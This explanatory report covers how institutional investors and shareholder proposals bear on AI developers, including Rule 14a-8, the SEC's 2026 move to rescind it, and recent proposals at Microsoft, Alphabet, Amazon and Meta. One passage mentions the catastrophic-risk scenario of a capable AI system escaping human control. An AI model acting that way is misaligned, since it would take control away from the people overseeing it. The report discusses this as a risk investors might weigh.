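# Institutional Investor Engagement and Shareholder Proposals on AI Risk

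## How shareholders can influence a company that builds AI

Institutional investors are organisations that invest other people's money, such as pension funds, sovereign funds, insurers and fund managers. Together they own most of the shares of the listed companies that build advanced AI, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. Shareholders have the right to question a company's managers, vote on its board members, put proposals to other shareholders and sometimes sue. Some investors have used these rights to press AI companies over the harm their products may do. It is much less clear how investors would treat a developer that delayed, limited or stopped work on a model because it thought the model unsafe. They might support this restraint, or they might mainly push the developer to go ahead.

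### From saver to vote

A teacher whose pension fund owns part of Microsoft will almost never vote on anything at Microsoft. The OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* distinguishes two kinds of institution that stand between people like her and the company. An asset owner, such as a pension fund, an insurer or a sovereign fund, holds money for its beneficiaries. It can buy shares itself or pay an asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, to invest for it. The manager then often casts the votes as well. When people buy a fund directly, there is no asset owner in between, but the manager still casts the votes. At Vanguard, an in-house team writes the voting policy, votes the shares and talks to companies on behalf of the firm's index funds.

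These managers have grown very large. By the OECD's count, asset managers held 65 percent of US listed shares in 2024, and the twenty biggest ran $56 trillion, up from $30 trillion in 2015. At Amazon, according to the data service Boardroom Alpha, two Vanguard firms held about 7 percent between them in 2026 and State Street 3.7 percent, and the ten largest institutional positions came to roughly 22 percent of the company. Nobody in that list controls Amazon, but a handful of voting teams could swing a close vote there. (At Alphabet and Meta they could not, because dual-class shares give the founders extra votes.)

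Much of the money is in index funds, which hold every company on a published list, whatever their managers think of those companies. Such a fund cannot drop Amazon over its conduct, and the fund's manager has little to gain by improving Amazon. A stock-picker has already paid to study the company and earns more if it beats the market. An index manager has to pay for that research separately, and any gain from one better-run company barely affects a portfolio of hundreds or thousands. Some investors avoid the expense by following a proxy adviser, a firm that sells voting recommendations. Others do not vote at all. Japan's public pension fund tried to address the problem by paying several of its index managers extra to engage with companies, and some of those companies' ESG scores (ratings on environmental, social and governance matters) later improved.

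An asset owner that dislikes how its manager votes can sometimes take the votes back, an arrangement known as pass-through voting. The OECD sees drawbacks in this because a small pension fund may lack the staff to judge complicated questions, and a manager that no longer controls a single block of votes has less influence when it talks to a board.

### What boards and investors owe

Directors of a US company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and courts seldom overturn a business decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and with no private stake in the result. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the board's task as representing "the balanced, best interests of the shareholders as a whole". These duties don't oblige a board to release a model as fast as it can. Directors could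 easily defend holding a model back because an accident could ruin the company, but they would have a weaker defence if they did so purely to protect strangers, at a lasting cost to shareholders.

Institutional investors have a duty to put their clients' best interests first. *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (de Oliveira, De La Cruz and Tank, 2026), a summary of the OECD's work, describes this duty as "in theory simple". In practice, an investor may not sacrifice returns for a social or environmental goal unless the client has clearly told it to. Many clients have not given such clear instructions, and a vague mandate leaves the decision to the manager. Courts and regulators rarely intervene except in cases of plain neglect or a conflict of interest.

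A fund manager who wanted a developer to pause would need either clients who have asked for it or an argument that the pause protects their money. That argument is easier to make for a "universal owner", an investor so diversified that damage to the wider economy hurts its other holdings. A manager with neither could still vote for a pause and probably wouldn't be sued, but would be taking a risk for very little reward.

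### What an annual meeting decides

Once a year, shareholders of a listed company vote on items proposed mostly by the board. *Our voting* (2025), a review by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign fund, divides the typical ballot into director elections, executive pay, the choice of auditor, changes to the company's capital and shareholder proposals. Director elections make up nearly four in ten of the items on which the fund votes. The fund supports the board by default, and in the first half of 2025 it voted against the board on 5 percent of proposals.

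Microsoft's meeting in December 2025 is a fair specimen. The ballot had ten items: the election of twelve directors, an advisory vote on executive pay, the auditor, a stock plan for employees and six shareholder proposals. Shareholders saw the six because Rule 14a-8, a US securities rule, obliges a company to print qualifying proposals in its own voting papers. (In September 2026, as Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reported, the regulator was moving to end federal oversight of them.)

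Each item needed a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count. Brokers could vote shares without instructions from their owners only on the auditor, so those 1.1 billion shares, about 18 percent of all shares represented, did not count on the other items. Microsoft's published results were lopsided, as is usual. Every director won, the least popular with 91.5 percent, and all six shareholder proposals lost, with support ranging from 0.7 percent to 27.5 percent.

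A company's board sends shareholders voting recommendations with the ballot, and most shareholders follow them. For Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, the board recommended voting for every director and management proposal and against every shareholder proposal.

### The means of influence, from mildest to strongest

1. Private dialogue, which investors call engagement: the investor writes to managers or directors or meets them, and the company is free to do nothing.
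2. An advisory shareholder proposal: the investor puts a request to a vote of all shareholders, in public, and the board may lawfully ignore the result.
3. A vote against a director: the investor tries to cost a named person a seat, or at least to embarrass that person with a poor result.
4. A binding resolution or a lawsuit: the investor tries to compel the company, through its own constitution or through a court.
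5. Sale of the shares: the investor gives up on the company, and gives up its votes too.

Investors tend to escalate one step at a time. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, a public proposal usually follows unsuccessful private talks. Norges Bank Investment Management likewise votes against directors only when dialogue or a specific event has left it dissatisfied. In the first half of 2025, it identified 182 companies with a heightened risk of failing on environmental or social matters, reviewed each one, and voted against the boards of 24.

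Shareholder proposals in the United States and Canada are mostly advisory, while in Japan and Australia shareholders can submit only binding ones, typically as amendments to the company's governing documents. Binding proposals have more legal force, but they also lose votes, because an investor may agree with a request and still think it too rigid to write into those documents.

This order is rough, and the force of each method depends on who joins in. An advisory vote can move a board if enough shareholders back it, and Norges Bank Investment Management still values such votes for that reason. According to the OECD, the hedge fund Engine No. 1 owned less than 0.02 percent of the oil company Exxon Mobil in 2021 but won three seats on its board by persuading large index funds and pension funds to vote for its candidates. Selling shares is the most drastic step an investor can take, but the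 buyer may care less about safety than the seller did.

### What investors mean by AI risk

When investors speak of AI risk, they mostly mean harms that are already happening. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* gives a list, compiled at ISS, one of the two main proxy advisers, of topics these proposals have covered: misinformation, privacy, copyright, child safety, biased hiring, surveillance and censorship by customers, weapons, workers displaced by automation, and the energy and water that data centres consume. The list defines AI-related proposals broadly, including some that do not mention AI but went to companies whose business depends on it. Alphabet's 2026 ballot covered a similar range, including climate, water, data privacy, AI-generated misinformation and the board's oversight of AI, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing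 summary* (2026).

Microsoft shareholders, for example, are due to vote on December 8, 2026 on a proposal asking the company to publish a report on how well it checks whether customers, including armies, misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, filed it. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proposal's supporters point to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians, and to reports that US immigration authorities rely on the company's technology.

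These allegations are grave, but Microsoft could satisfy the request in full and keep training larger models at the same speed. Companies could also address most everyday AI harms without slowing their training. The victims are identifiable, the harm comes from a particular use of a product, and a company can respond by adding a filter or contract term, refusing a customer, or making a disclosure.

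Catastrophic risk is the risk that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control or give someone the means to kill very large numbers of people. This harm has not happened yet, and if it does, it may be too late to correct. Because the risk comes from the model's capabilities, a better policy on customers would not remove it. People propose slowing development instead, but a developer that slows down loses its lead over competitors and perhaps much of the revenue its shareholders are counting on.

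In 2026 the most prominent calls to slow AI development came from inside the industry. In July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. They wanted safety and security measures to have time to catch up (ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). They thought there was a real possibility that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and they wanted the United States to lead an international effort to set the pace (凤凰网, *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度*, 2026, a Chinese account based on Bloomberg's reporting). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down (Daily Sabah, *AI leaders call to slow development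 amid fears for humanity's future*, 2026).

The staff sent their letter to the government, not to the shareholders. Mishra's published list includes neither loss of control nor a pause in development, though his article mentions "safety and security concerns" in passing. The two subjects overlap slightly, since weapons are on the list and a proposal for stronger board oversight of AI could cover catastrophic risk if the board chose to read it that way. But an investor who votes for a report on misinformation has not shown any view on whether a developer should stop.

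### Would investors back restraint, ignore it or punish it?

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer announced a six-month delay to its next model because of poor test results. Investors could support the decision, be indifferent to it, or punish the company for it.

Investors who backed a delay would vote for proposals that set conditions on training or release, as well as proposals that ask for reports. They would re-elect the directors who had approved the delay, by the usual margins, even after a bad quarter. Asset owners would include catastrophic risk in the instructions they give their managers. The most convincing sign of support would be a large shareholder publicly defending the delay while the share price was falling.

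Indifference is harder to identify, because it looks like ordinary voting. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it evaluated at US companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). One of the firm's two voting teams explained its reticence on such questions in a report on its talks with companies, writing that it does not use those talks to pursue public policy, which it considers a job for elected officials (Vanguard, 2026). A manager with that outlook would presumably vote against a proposal for a pause, but it might equally leave alone a board that chose to pause, at least until returns suffered. A record of voting no is therefore poor evidence that an investor opposes restraint. Even an investor who cares about the subject may vote no because the proposal is badly drafted or limits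 the board's discretion.

Shareholders could punish a developer for a delay by selling shares and driving down the price, voting against the directors responsible, supporting a hedge fund's campaign to replace them, or suing. Shareholders already sue over AI when growth disappoints. *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, June 2026) describes a suit that accuses Microsoft of misleading investors with rosy claims about its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI. The complaint is about what Microsoft told investors, not how fast it moved. Still, a developer that promised rapid growth and then paused would disappoint shareholders in a similar way, and they would examine its earlier statements just as closely.

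Votes and share prices also depend on different investors. Index funds cannot sell their shares in a single company, so they can express their view of a pause only through votes and private talks. Active investors move the price when they trade, and they may sell because they expect lower revenue, without having an opinion on whether the pause was wise. A developer's share price could therefore fall while its largest shareholders still vote with it.

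## How a proposal reaches the ballot, and the plan to end the rule behind it

Shareholders can vote on restraint only if someone puts a proposal on the ballot. In the United States, people have usually done this under Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, adopted in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the SEC reasoned that a company's voting papers would mislead shareholders if they left out proposals that management knew were coming. The rule makes filing very cheap, because the company prints the proposal and sends it to every shareholder. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. By then, its staff had stopped settling disputes over which proposals companies could leave out.

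### Who may file a proposal

Fairly small investors can use the rule. The SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, which is the text of the rule, requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. These tiers date from 2020, and before then $2,000 held for one year was enough, according to the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020).

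Each person may file one proposal per meeting, and it may not exceed 500 words, including its supporting argument. The filer must keep the shares until the meeting and offer the company times to talk between 10 and 30 days after filing. Someone must attend the meeting to present the proposal. If nobody does, without a good excuse, the company may leave out all of that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

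A company must receive a proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its previous proxy statement, the document that lists the ballot items. Alphabet filed its last one on April 24, 2026, so a proposal for its 2027 meeting has to arrive by about Christmas 2026. If the meeting is again in June, shareholders will vote more than five months later. An AI developer can easily release a new model in that time, so a proposal about a particular model may be out of date before the vote.

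### What a company may leave out

A company can omit a proposal that breaks these procedural rules if it notifies the filer of the fault within 14 days and the filer doesn't fix it within the next 14. It can also omit a proposal on any of thirteen grounds concerning the proposal's content or history, but it must show that the ground applies. Some of these grounds are mundane, such as that the proposal pursues a personal grievance, specifies the amount of a dividend, or duplicates another proposal on the same ballot.

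For AI proposals, the most important ground for exclusion is "ordinary business". A company may leave out a proposal about its everyday operations, since shareholders can't sensibly manage a business by voting once a year. The SEC has long made an exception for proposals that focus on a policy issue significant enough to go beyond day-to-day matters. Even then, the company can object that the proposal micromanages it by demanding intricate detail or dictating a particular method or deadline for a complex policy.

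SEC staff guidance from February 2025, presented by agency official LaMothe, gives two climate proposals from 2019 as examples. Staff let Devon Energy leave out a request for annual reporting on emissions targets aligned with the Paris climate agreement, because they thought it would in effect force the company to adopt such targets. They did not let Anadarko Petroleum leave out a request for a report on "if, and how" it planned to reduce its contribution to climate change, because the request left the decision to managers.

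The same test makes it harder to get a vote on restraint. A proposal asking a developer to report on whether, and in what circumstances, it would delay a model resembles the one at Anadarko. A proposal asking it to delay its next model by six months sets a method and a deadline, and staff would probably have let the company leave it out. Wording it as a request would not have helped, because the guidance on micromanagement treats advisory and binding proposals alike. The rule therefore gives filers a good reason to ask for reports about AI safety rather than for a decision to stop, whatever they would prefer.

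Companies can also exclude a proposal for lack of relevance, which could matter for some uses of AI. This ground covers operations that account for less than 5 percent of a company's assets, earnings and sales and are not "otherwise significantly related" to its business. In 1985 a federal court, citing ethical and social significance, stopped a company from excluding a proposal about a product line worth 0.05 percent of its assets. Staff sometimes relied on that ruling afterwards, but in 2025 they said they would instead consider the matter's significance to the company. A cloud contract with one army could be a very small part of Microsoft's or Amazon's sales, so a filer would have to link it to a significant effect on the business. The possibility of damage to the company's reputation would not be enough alone.

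### Returning after a defeat

Most proposals lose, and a filer who wants to try again needs to have won enough support in the last vote. A company may leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject if shareholders have voted on it in the past five calendar years, most recently in the past three, and the latest vote fell below a set level. There are three levels, which rise with repeated attempts, and the 2020 amendments raised all of them.

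| Votes on the subject in the past five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Support needed before the change |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| Two | 15 percent | 6 percent |
| Three or more | 25 percent | 10 percent |

These thresholds are already affecting AI proposals. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published by one of the two main proxy advisers, the proposal won 12.4 percent at Alphabet in 2025 and 12.3 percent in 2026. At Meta it won 9.9 percent and then 10.2 percent. Both companies may now refuse to print it until 2030. It would have cleared the old threshold at both. (Founders' extra votes make the hurdle harder to clear at these two companies than at Amazon.)

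At Amazon, a proposal requesting a report on how AI and data centres affect the company's emissions targets won 20.1 percent of the vote in 2025 and 18.4 percent in 2026. If those were the first two votes on the subject, the filers can resubmit the proposal in 2027, but it will need 25 percent that year to be eligible again.

The case for high thresholds is that shareholders shouldn't have to keep paying to consider a question they have firmly rejected. The SEC had this concern when it tightened the rule in 1983. But high thresholds work better for subjects on which opinion is settled than for those on which it is changing quickly. Investors might vote down an AI proposal in 2026 and change their minds after a serious accident in 2027, but by then the company could be free to keep the question off the ballot for another two years.

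### How SEC staff acted as referee, and why they stopped

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal normally first asked the SEC's staff for their view. It had to send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before filing its final voting papers, with a copy to the filer, who could respond. If staff agreed with the company, they replied that they would not recommend enforcement action against it, which is why lawyers call this the no-action process. The replies were informal and not binding, so a disappointed filer could still go to court, but Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years.

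Early AI proposals fared well under this system. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, asked Apple and Disney to report on their use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. Both companies argued that the proposals concerned ordinary business. In January 2024 SEC staff sided with the AFL-CIO in both cases, and the proposals went to a vote within months. The guidance at the time made it relatively easy for filers to rely on an issue's importance to society.

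The February 2025 guidance withdrew that approach. Staff would now consider whether an issue was significant to the particular company, and they brought back stricter guidance on micromanagement from 2018 and 2019. The company-specific test probably matters little at companies like Alphabet or Microsoft, where AI is clearly significant, but the micromanagement guidance could do more damage. Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025) found that staff were soon letting companies leave out proposals on lobbying disclosure of a kind staff had accepted since at least 2011.

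On November 17, 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that its staff would give no view on most omissions until the end of September 2026, citing a backlog after a long government shutdown. A company could still get a no-objection letter from staff if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, but staff would not check the declaration. Staff would still review only claims that a proposal was improper under state law.

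In August 2026 staff ended that exception too and stopped issuing the letters. Under the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), a company must still tell the SEC and the filer what it plans to leave out and why, but staff will not respond.

### What happened at Amazon

Amazon is a useful case for judging how much staff review mattered, because it tries to omit more proposals than the other large AI companies that met that spring. In 2025, by Glass Lewis' count, it gave notice that it intended to omit twelve proposals. Staff agreed to five of the omissions, filers withdrew three proposals, and the remaining four went to a vote. In 2026, with no staff review, Amazon gave notice on seven, and none went to a vote.

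Glass Lewis concludes that the absence of review had a significant effect on Amazon's ballot. That seems right, though the effect is smaller than it first looks. Amazon tried to remove fewer proposals in 2026, and the number of those that did not reach the ballot fell from eight to seven. In 2025, four of the nine proposals that filers did not withdraw reached the ballot. At the same rate, about three of the seven would have reached it in 2026. Amazon may also have chosen more carefully which proposals to try to remove, or some filers may have withdrawn theirs after reaching a deal. Some of these proposals may not have been about AI.

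Other companies didn't follow. Alphabet filed one notice in each year, and Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026. Founders hold a majority of the votes at both companies, so they can include a proposal in their proxy materials and be certain of defeating it, while Amazon has more to lose from an embarrassing result.

Some filers elsewhere went to court. In February 2026 a New York City pension fund sued AT&T for omitting its proposal on workforce diversity data on the ground that it concerned ordinary business, and the two sides settled. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) reports that governance experts consulted by Reuters counted six federal lawsuits over omissions that season, five of which ended in the filers' favour.

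The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, took the small number of lawsuits as evidence that the process could work without his staff. In July he said the withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. He also argued that companies had left out proposals at much the same rate as before, but the same forum's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* finds that they left out fewer, presumably because they feared being sued. Either way, there was no general rush to exclude proposals. But the threat of a lawsuit matters only while there is a federal rule to sue under, so the quiet 2026 season is weak evidence of what companies would do without one. Many small filers also lack the lawyers and money that a city pension fund can use to sue.

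### The plan to abolish the rule

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. The proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents.

Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC power over how companies solicit shareholders' votes. The SEC's main argument for ending the rule is now that obliging companies to carry other people's proposals exceeds that power and intrudes on state corporate law (SEC, 2026). Investors who petitioned the agency to keep the rule replied that Section 14(a) gives it broad authority to regulate voting papers in the public interest and to protect investors. Their petition, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, notes that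 the SEC affirmed this authority repeatedly, including in 1976 and 1983.

The case for the federal rule depends largely on whether state law lets shareholders raise advisory proposals at meetings. If it does, the 1942 reasoning still applies: shareholders should know what will come up, since nearly all of them vote in advance. If it doesn't, there is nothing to disclose, and the federal rule looks more like the source of a new right. A court may well have to decide this. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who said litigation could challenge the rescission and put it on hold.

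The SEC also argues on practical grounds that many of the original justifications for the federal rule have weakened or were never borne out, and that the rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. Malinconico, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, adds that rescission would end the swings in interpretation that come with each new administration. The complaint is fair, given the 2021 and 2025 guidance, but a stable federal rule would also solve the problem.

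The SEC expects rescinding the rule to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). Those figures imply about 800 proposals a year across the US market. McRitchie, a shareholder activist who is urging Congress to oppose the plan, objects that the SEC assigned no dollar value to the rule's benefits. He cites research that found companies' shares gained about 1.3 percent when a governance proposal passed, and an SEC staff study that found a gain of about half a percent from proposals to let shareholders nominate directors on the company's ballot.

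That is a reasonable answer to the general question of cost, since a 1 percent gain at one large company would be many times the SEC's annual estimate. It is a much weaker answer for AI, because the research covers proposals on how companies are run, and the first figure covers only those that passed. AI proposals at the large developers have failed, and any benefit from safer AI might go largely to people who own no shares in the company.

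Investor groups have mostly asked the SEC to repair the rule. The July petition, as ESG Dive reported, offered ways to streamline how companies omit proposals and suggested that the agency could keep the rule while ending the no-action process. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, asked the SEC in November to withdraw the plan. Comments closed on November 20, 2026, and the final vote had not taken place as of December 1. McRitchie thinks it could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. People now filing AI proposals for those meetings don't know whether the rule will still exist when the ballots go out. McRitchie wants the SEC to apply the current rule to proposals they have already submitted.

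### What state law would leave

Without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder could still try to raise a proposal at the meeting under the company's bylaws and could pay to send voting papers to other shareholders. The expense can be small. Jones Day, in a paper warning companies about this route, notes that the AFL-CIO put five proposals to the coal producer Warrior Met Coal in 2024 and reportedly spent only $15,000 on soliciting votes. The bylaws that govern such proposals typically set no minimum shareholding and no limit on the number of proposals, so in theory the owner of one share could submit dozens. However, boards can often change those bylaws without a shareholder vote, and would have good reason to if dozens of proposals arrived.

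A second part of the SEC's plan would make this route harder. Shareholders who return a company's voting card authorise its managers to vote their shares. The SEC wants to amend Rule 14a-4 so that managers can use this authority more widely on proposals that will come up at the meeting but do not appear on the card. Shareholders could prevent this by ticking a box, but anyone who overlooked it would in effect give management a vote against a proposal they might never have heard of. The filer would have to reach those shareholders first and persuade them to act. A companion proposal would take away one cheap way to do so, the notices on the SEC's website in which investors publish their arguments to other shareholders.

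State law might not protect advisory proposals. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and Fenwick explains that the state's corporate statute does not expressly provide for such proposals, although lawyers have long assumed that they are proper. In October 2025 Atkins invited companies to argue that Delaware law gives shareholders no right to bring them. According to JD Supra's *SEC Chairman’s “Make IPOs Great Again” Project*, he had "high confidence" that SEC staff would honour the argument. This was the ground that staff continued to review after November 2025, but no company used it in the following season, perhaps because none wanted to be the first to tell its investors that they had no right to make such proposals.

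Texas has been more direct. Since September 2025, its law has let some listed companies require anyone bringing a proposal to hold $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares for six months, and to solicit the holders of 67 percent of the voting power. A large pension fund could meet the ownership requirement, but a religious order with a few thousand dollars of stock could not. Morrison Foerster (2025) judged that a company that adopted the Texas standard could presumably use it to exclude proposals even while the federal rule remained in force. Webb and Gambetta found market participants worried about a "race to bottom", in which states compete for companies by offering their managers ever more protection from shareholders.

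Companies could also choose to keep accepting proposals. Microsoft agreed in a settlement with the NLPC to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, Holloway reported. If the commitment lasts all year, it should cover the annual meeting Microsoft would normally hold that December. After that, Microsoft's board would have much more say over whether shareholders can put a question about AI on the ballot, unless the federal rule survives or the law of Washington State, where Microsoft is incorporated, protects the same rights.

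## What AI proposals ask for, who files them and how boards answer

Shareholders who have used Rule 14a-8 to raise AI have nearly always asked for a report. Cave, O’Brien and Hearon (2024), in *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, sorted 23 AI proposals submitted to US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. Twenty-one requested a report, and two asked to change the duties of board committees. None asked a company to withdraw a product, refuse a customer or delay a model.

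| Request | 2023 | January to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risks to human rights | 4 | 4 |
| Report on the use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it | 0 | 7 |
| Report on misinformation | 1 | 2 |
| Report on algorithms | 1 | 0 |
| Report on how the board oversees risk | 1 | 0 |
| Report on effects on workers | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the board's duties | 0 | 2 |
| Change in the company's conduct | 0 | 0 |

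Filers have mostly kept to asking for reports since then. All six shareholder proposals at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting did so, on subjects from censorship to the sale of AI tools to oil companies. Glass Lewis mentions a few exceptions at other companies. A shareholder asked Berkshire Hathaway in 2025 to create a board committee on AI, and another asked Amazon in 2026 to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers. Either change would affect who oversees AI or advises on it but leave decisions about the technology with the company.

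Some requested reports would put more pressure on a company than others. In 2026, Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet to hire an outside assessor to identify what more it could do against AI-generated falsehoods, and to publish a summary. This is about as close as a request for a report can get to asking a company to change its conduct, but Alphabet could publish the summary without taking any of the steps the assessor identified.

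### Why filers ask for reports

The SEC's rules explain part of this. Staff used to let companies omit proposals that dictated a method or a deadline, so filers learned to avoid both in their drafts. The ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other responsible investors, publishes a proposal on staff retention at the distributor Ferguson. The proposal ends with a note that the request "seeks disclosure only" and leaves even the format to the company.

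Most investors consider requests to rearrange a board's duties too prescriptive, according to Cave and colleagues. In 2022 and 2023, Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet for reports on its algorithms. In 2024, it asked Alphabet to make a board committee responsible for AI. That proposal received 7.4 percent of the vote, less than half the support for a proposal at the same meeting requesting a report on misinformation.

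Companies also readily agree to reports. In 2024 the AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at Comcast and Disney after both promised to disclose more about their use of AI. UnitedHealth, an insurer, made a similar promise to SHARE, a Canadian group that engages with companies on behalf of investors, and within months published a section on AI in its sustainability report. A filer who asks for a report may therefore get some disclosure without winning a vote, or even holding one. A developer seems unlikely to give up a product launch in return for the withdrawal of a proposal.

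### Who the filers are

Unions, socially responsible investment firms, religious investors and one group of public pension funds, New York City's, filed the 23 proposals. None of the biggest asset managers filed any. Some of the filers are tiny compared with the companies they petitioned. Arjuna Capital, which led the campaign on misinformation, managed $319 million, according to Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'*.

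Unions became interested in AI because of its effect on their members' jobs. The AFL-CIO was the most active filer in 2024, with six proposals, mostly at media and entertainment companies. Glass Lewis suggests that the 2023 strikes by actors and writers, in which AI was a central issue, probably drew attention to those companies. The Teamsters union asked the restaurant chain Chipotle how automation would affect its staff.

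Religious investors and some smaller funds have been filing such proposals for longer. By 2024, the American Baptist Home Mission Society had submitted the same proposal on surveillance to Amazon for five years in a row, and Harrington Investments had submitted one on facial recognition for six.

Conservative groups filed none of the 23, but they filed three of the six at Microsoft in December 2025. The National Center for Public Policy Research asked whether governments could use a Microsoft cybersecurity programme for censorship. A filer acting for the American Conservative Values ETF asked about bias in generative AI against religious and political views. The NLPC asked about training data.

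By 2026 a few larger institutions had also filed proposals. Parnassus Investments, a US fund manager, and PFA, a Danish pension company, filed one on board oversight at Alphabet together with SHARE.

### The same request from left and right

Arjuna Capital filed its proposal on misinformation at Microsoft in 2023 and at Meta and Alphabet in 2024. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the Meta version, which requested a yearly report on "the risks to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare" from Meta's role in spreading false information through generative AI. The proposal also asked Meta to explain what it planned to do about the harm and how it would measure whether that worked.

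The NLPC's 2025 proposal at Microsoft uses the same phrase about operations, finances and public welfare, and also asks for a yearly report on the company's remedies and how it measures them. It differs mainly in the source of the risk, which is the "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training AI. Arjuna's version came first, so the NLPC probably adapted it.

The financial arguments are also similar. According to Sustainable Investor's *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes*, Arjuna's side argued that convincing falsehoods would expose companies to regulation, lawsuits and reputational damage. The National Legal and Policy Center's *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* (2025) cites the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, and European privacy fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. It adds that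 customers would prefer a developer they trusted with their data. In the proposal itself, the group warns that Microsoft's "position in the AI arms race" is at stake. The group is arguing for more care in order to stay ahead, and an investor could accept all of this and still want Microsoft to move as fast as possible.

Arjuna's campaign came closer to a complaint about speed. Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and former Nirvana bassist, presented the proposal at the company's 2023 meeting. He accused Microsoft of releasing an immature technology "without the appropriate guardrails" and of putting short-term profit first in a rush to market. But shareholders were voting only on whether to request a report, not on whether Microsoft should slow down.

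Investors on the left and right also share concerns about surveillance. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, shareholders voted on the NLPC's data proposal and on one from Zevin Asset Management (2026), a responsible-investment firm, which asked for a report on gaps in how Alphabet protects customer and user data. At Microsoft, the NLPC and religious investors both fear that a government will use the company's technology to watch people who have no say in it. The NLPC is concerned about Microsoft's ties to American intelligence agencies, and the religious investors about its work for the Israeli military and US immigration authorities.

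Arjuna and the filer for the conservative fund disagreed about speech. Arjuna wanted companies to do more about misinformation, while the fund's filer objected to rules against "misinformation" and "hate speech" because, in its view, such vague terms invite the censorship of legitimate opinions. Microsoft could write both reports, but the resulting policy could hardly satisfy both filers.

Filers seeking votes gain more from the overlap in their concerns than from their disagreements. The NLPC's data proposal won more than 36 percent of the vote at Microsoft in 2024, compared with 21 percent for Arjuna's proposal the year before. The different subjects may explain the gap, but investors evidently did not hold the NLPC's conservatism against its proposal.

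### How a developer's customers use its AI

The religious investors' proposal at Microsoft is about whether the company's checks on customers work. It relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their products to violate human rights. To make the financial case, the filers say failures have already caused employee protests, a boycott and divestment campaign, and a complaint under European data law.

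Microsoft's board replied in 2025 that the company was "already doing what the proposal seeks". It cited regular impact assessments, contract terms that forbid misuse, and outside reviews by the Global Network Initiative, a group that assesses technology companies on privacy and free expression.

The same reply contained the best evidence for the other side. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. In August *The Guardian* published more precise allegations. Microsoft opened another review, and in September it announced that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service and that Microsoft had cut off some of the ministry's services. The 2026 version of the proposal, published by IPJC, a Catholic peace and justice group, points out that a newspaper had found what Microsoft's own checks had missed.

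The filers already knew that Microsoft had procedures and wanted to know how well they worked, so a long description of those procedures does not answer them. Slightly fewer shareholders filed the proposal in 2026 than in 2025, but together they held almost four times as much Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Other filers have raised the issue at Amazon, where a 2026 proposal in the database of the PRI, an investor network, cites the risk that immigration authorities will use data from Ring doorbell cameras.

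### Who on Alphabet's board is responsible for AI

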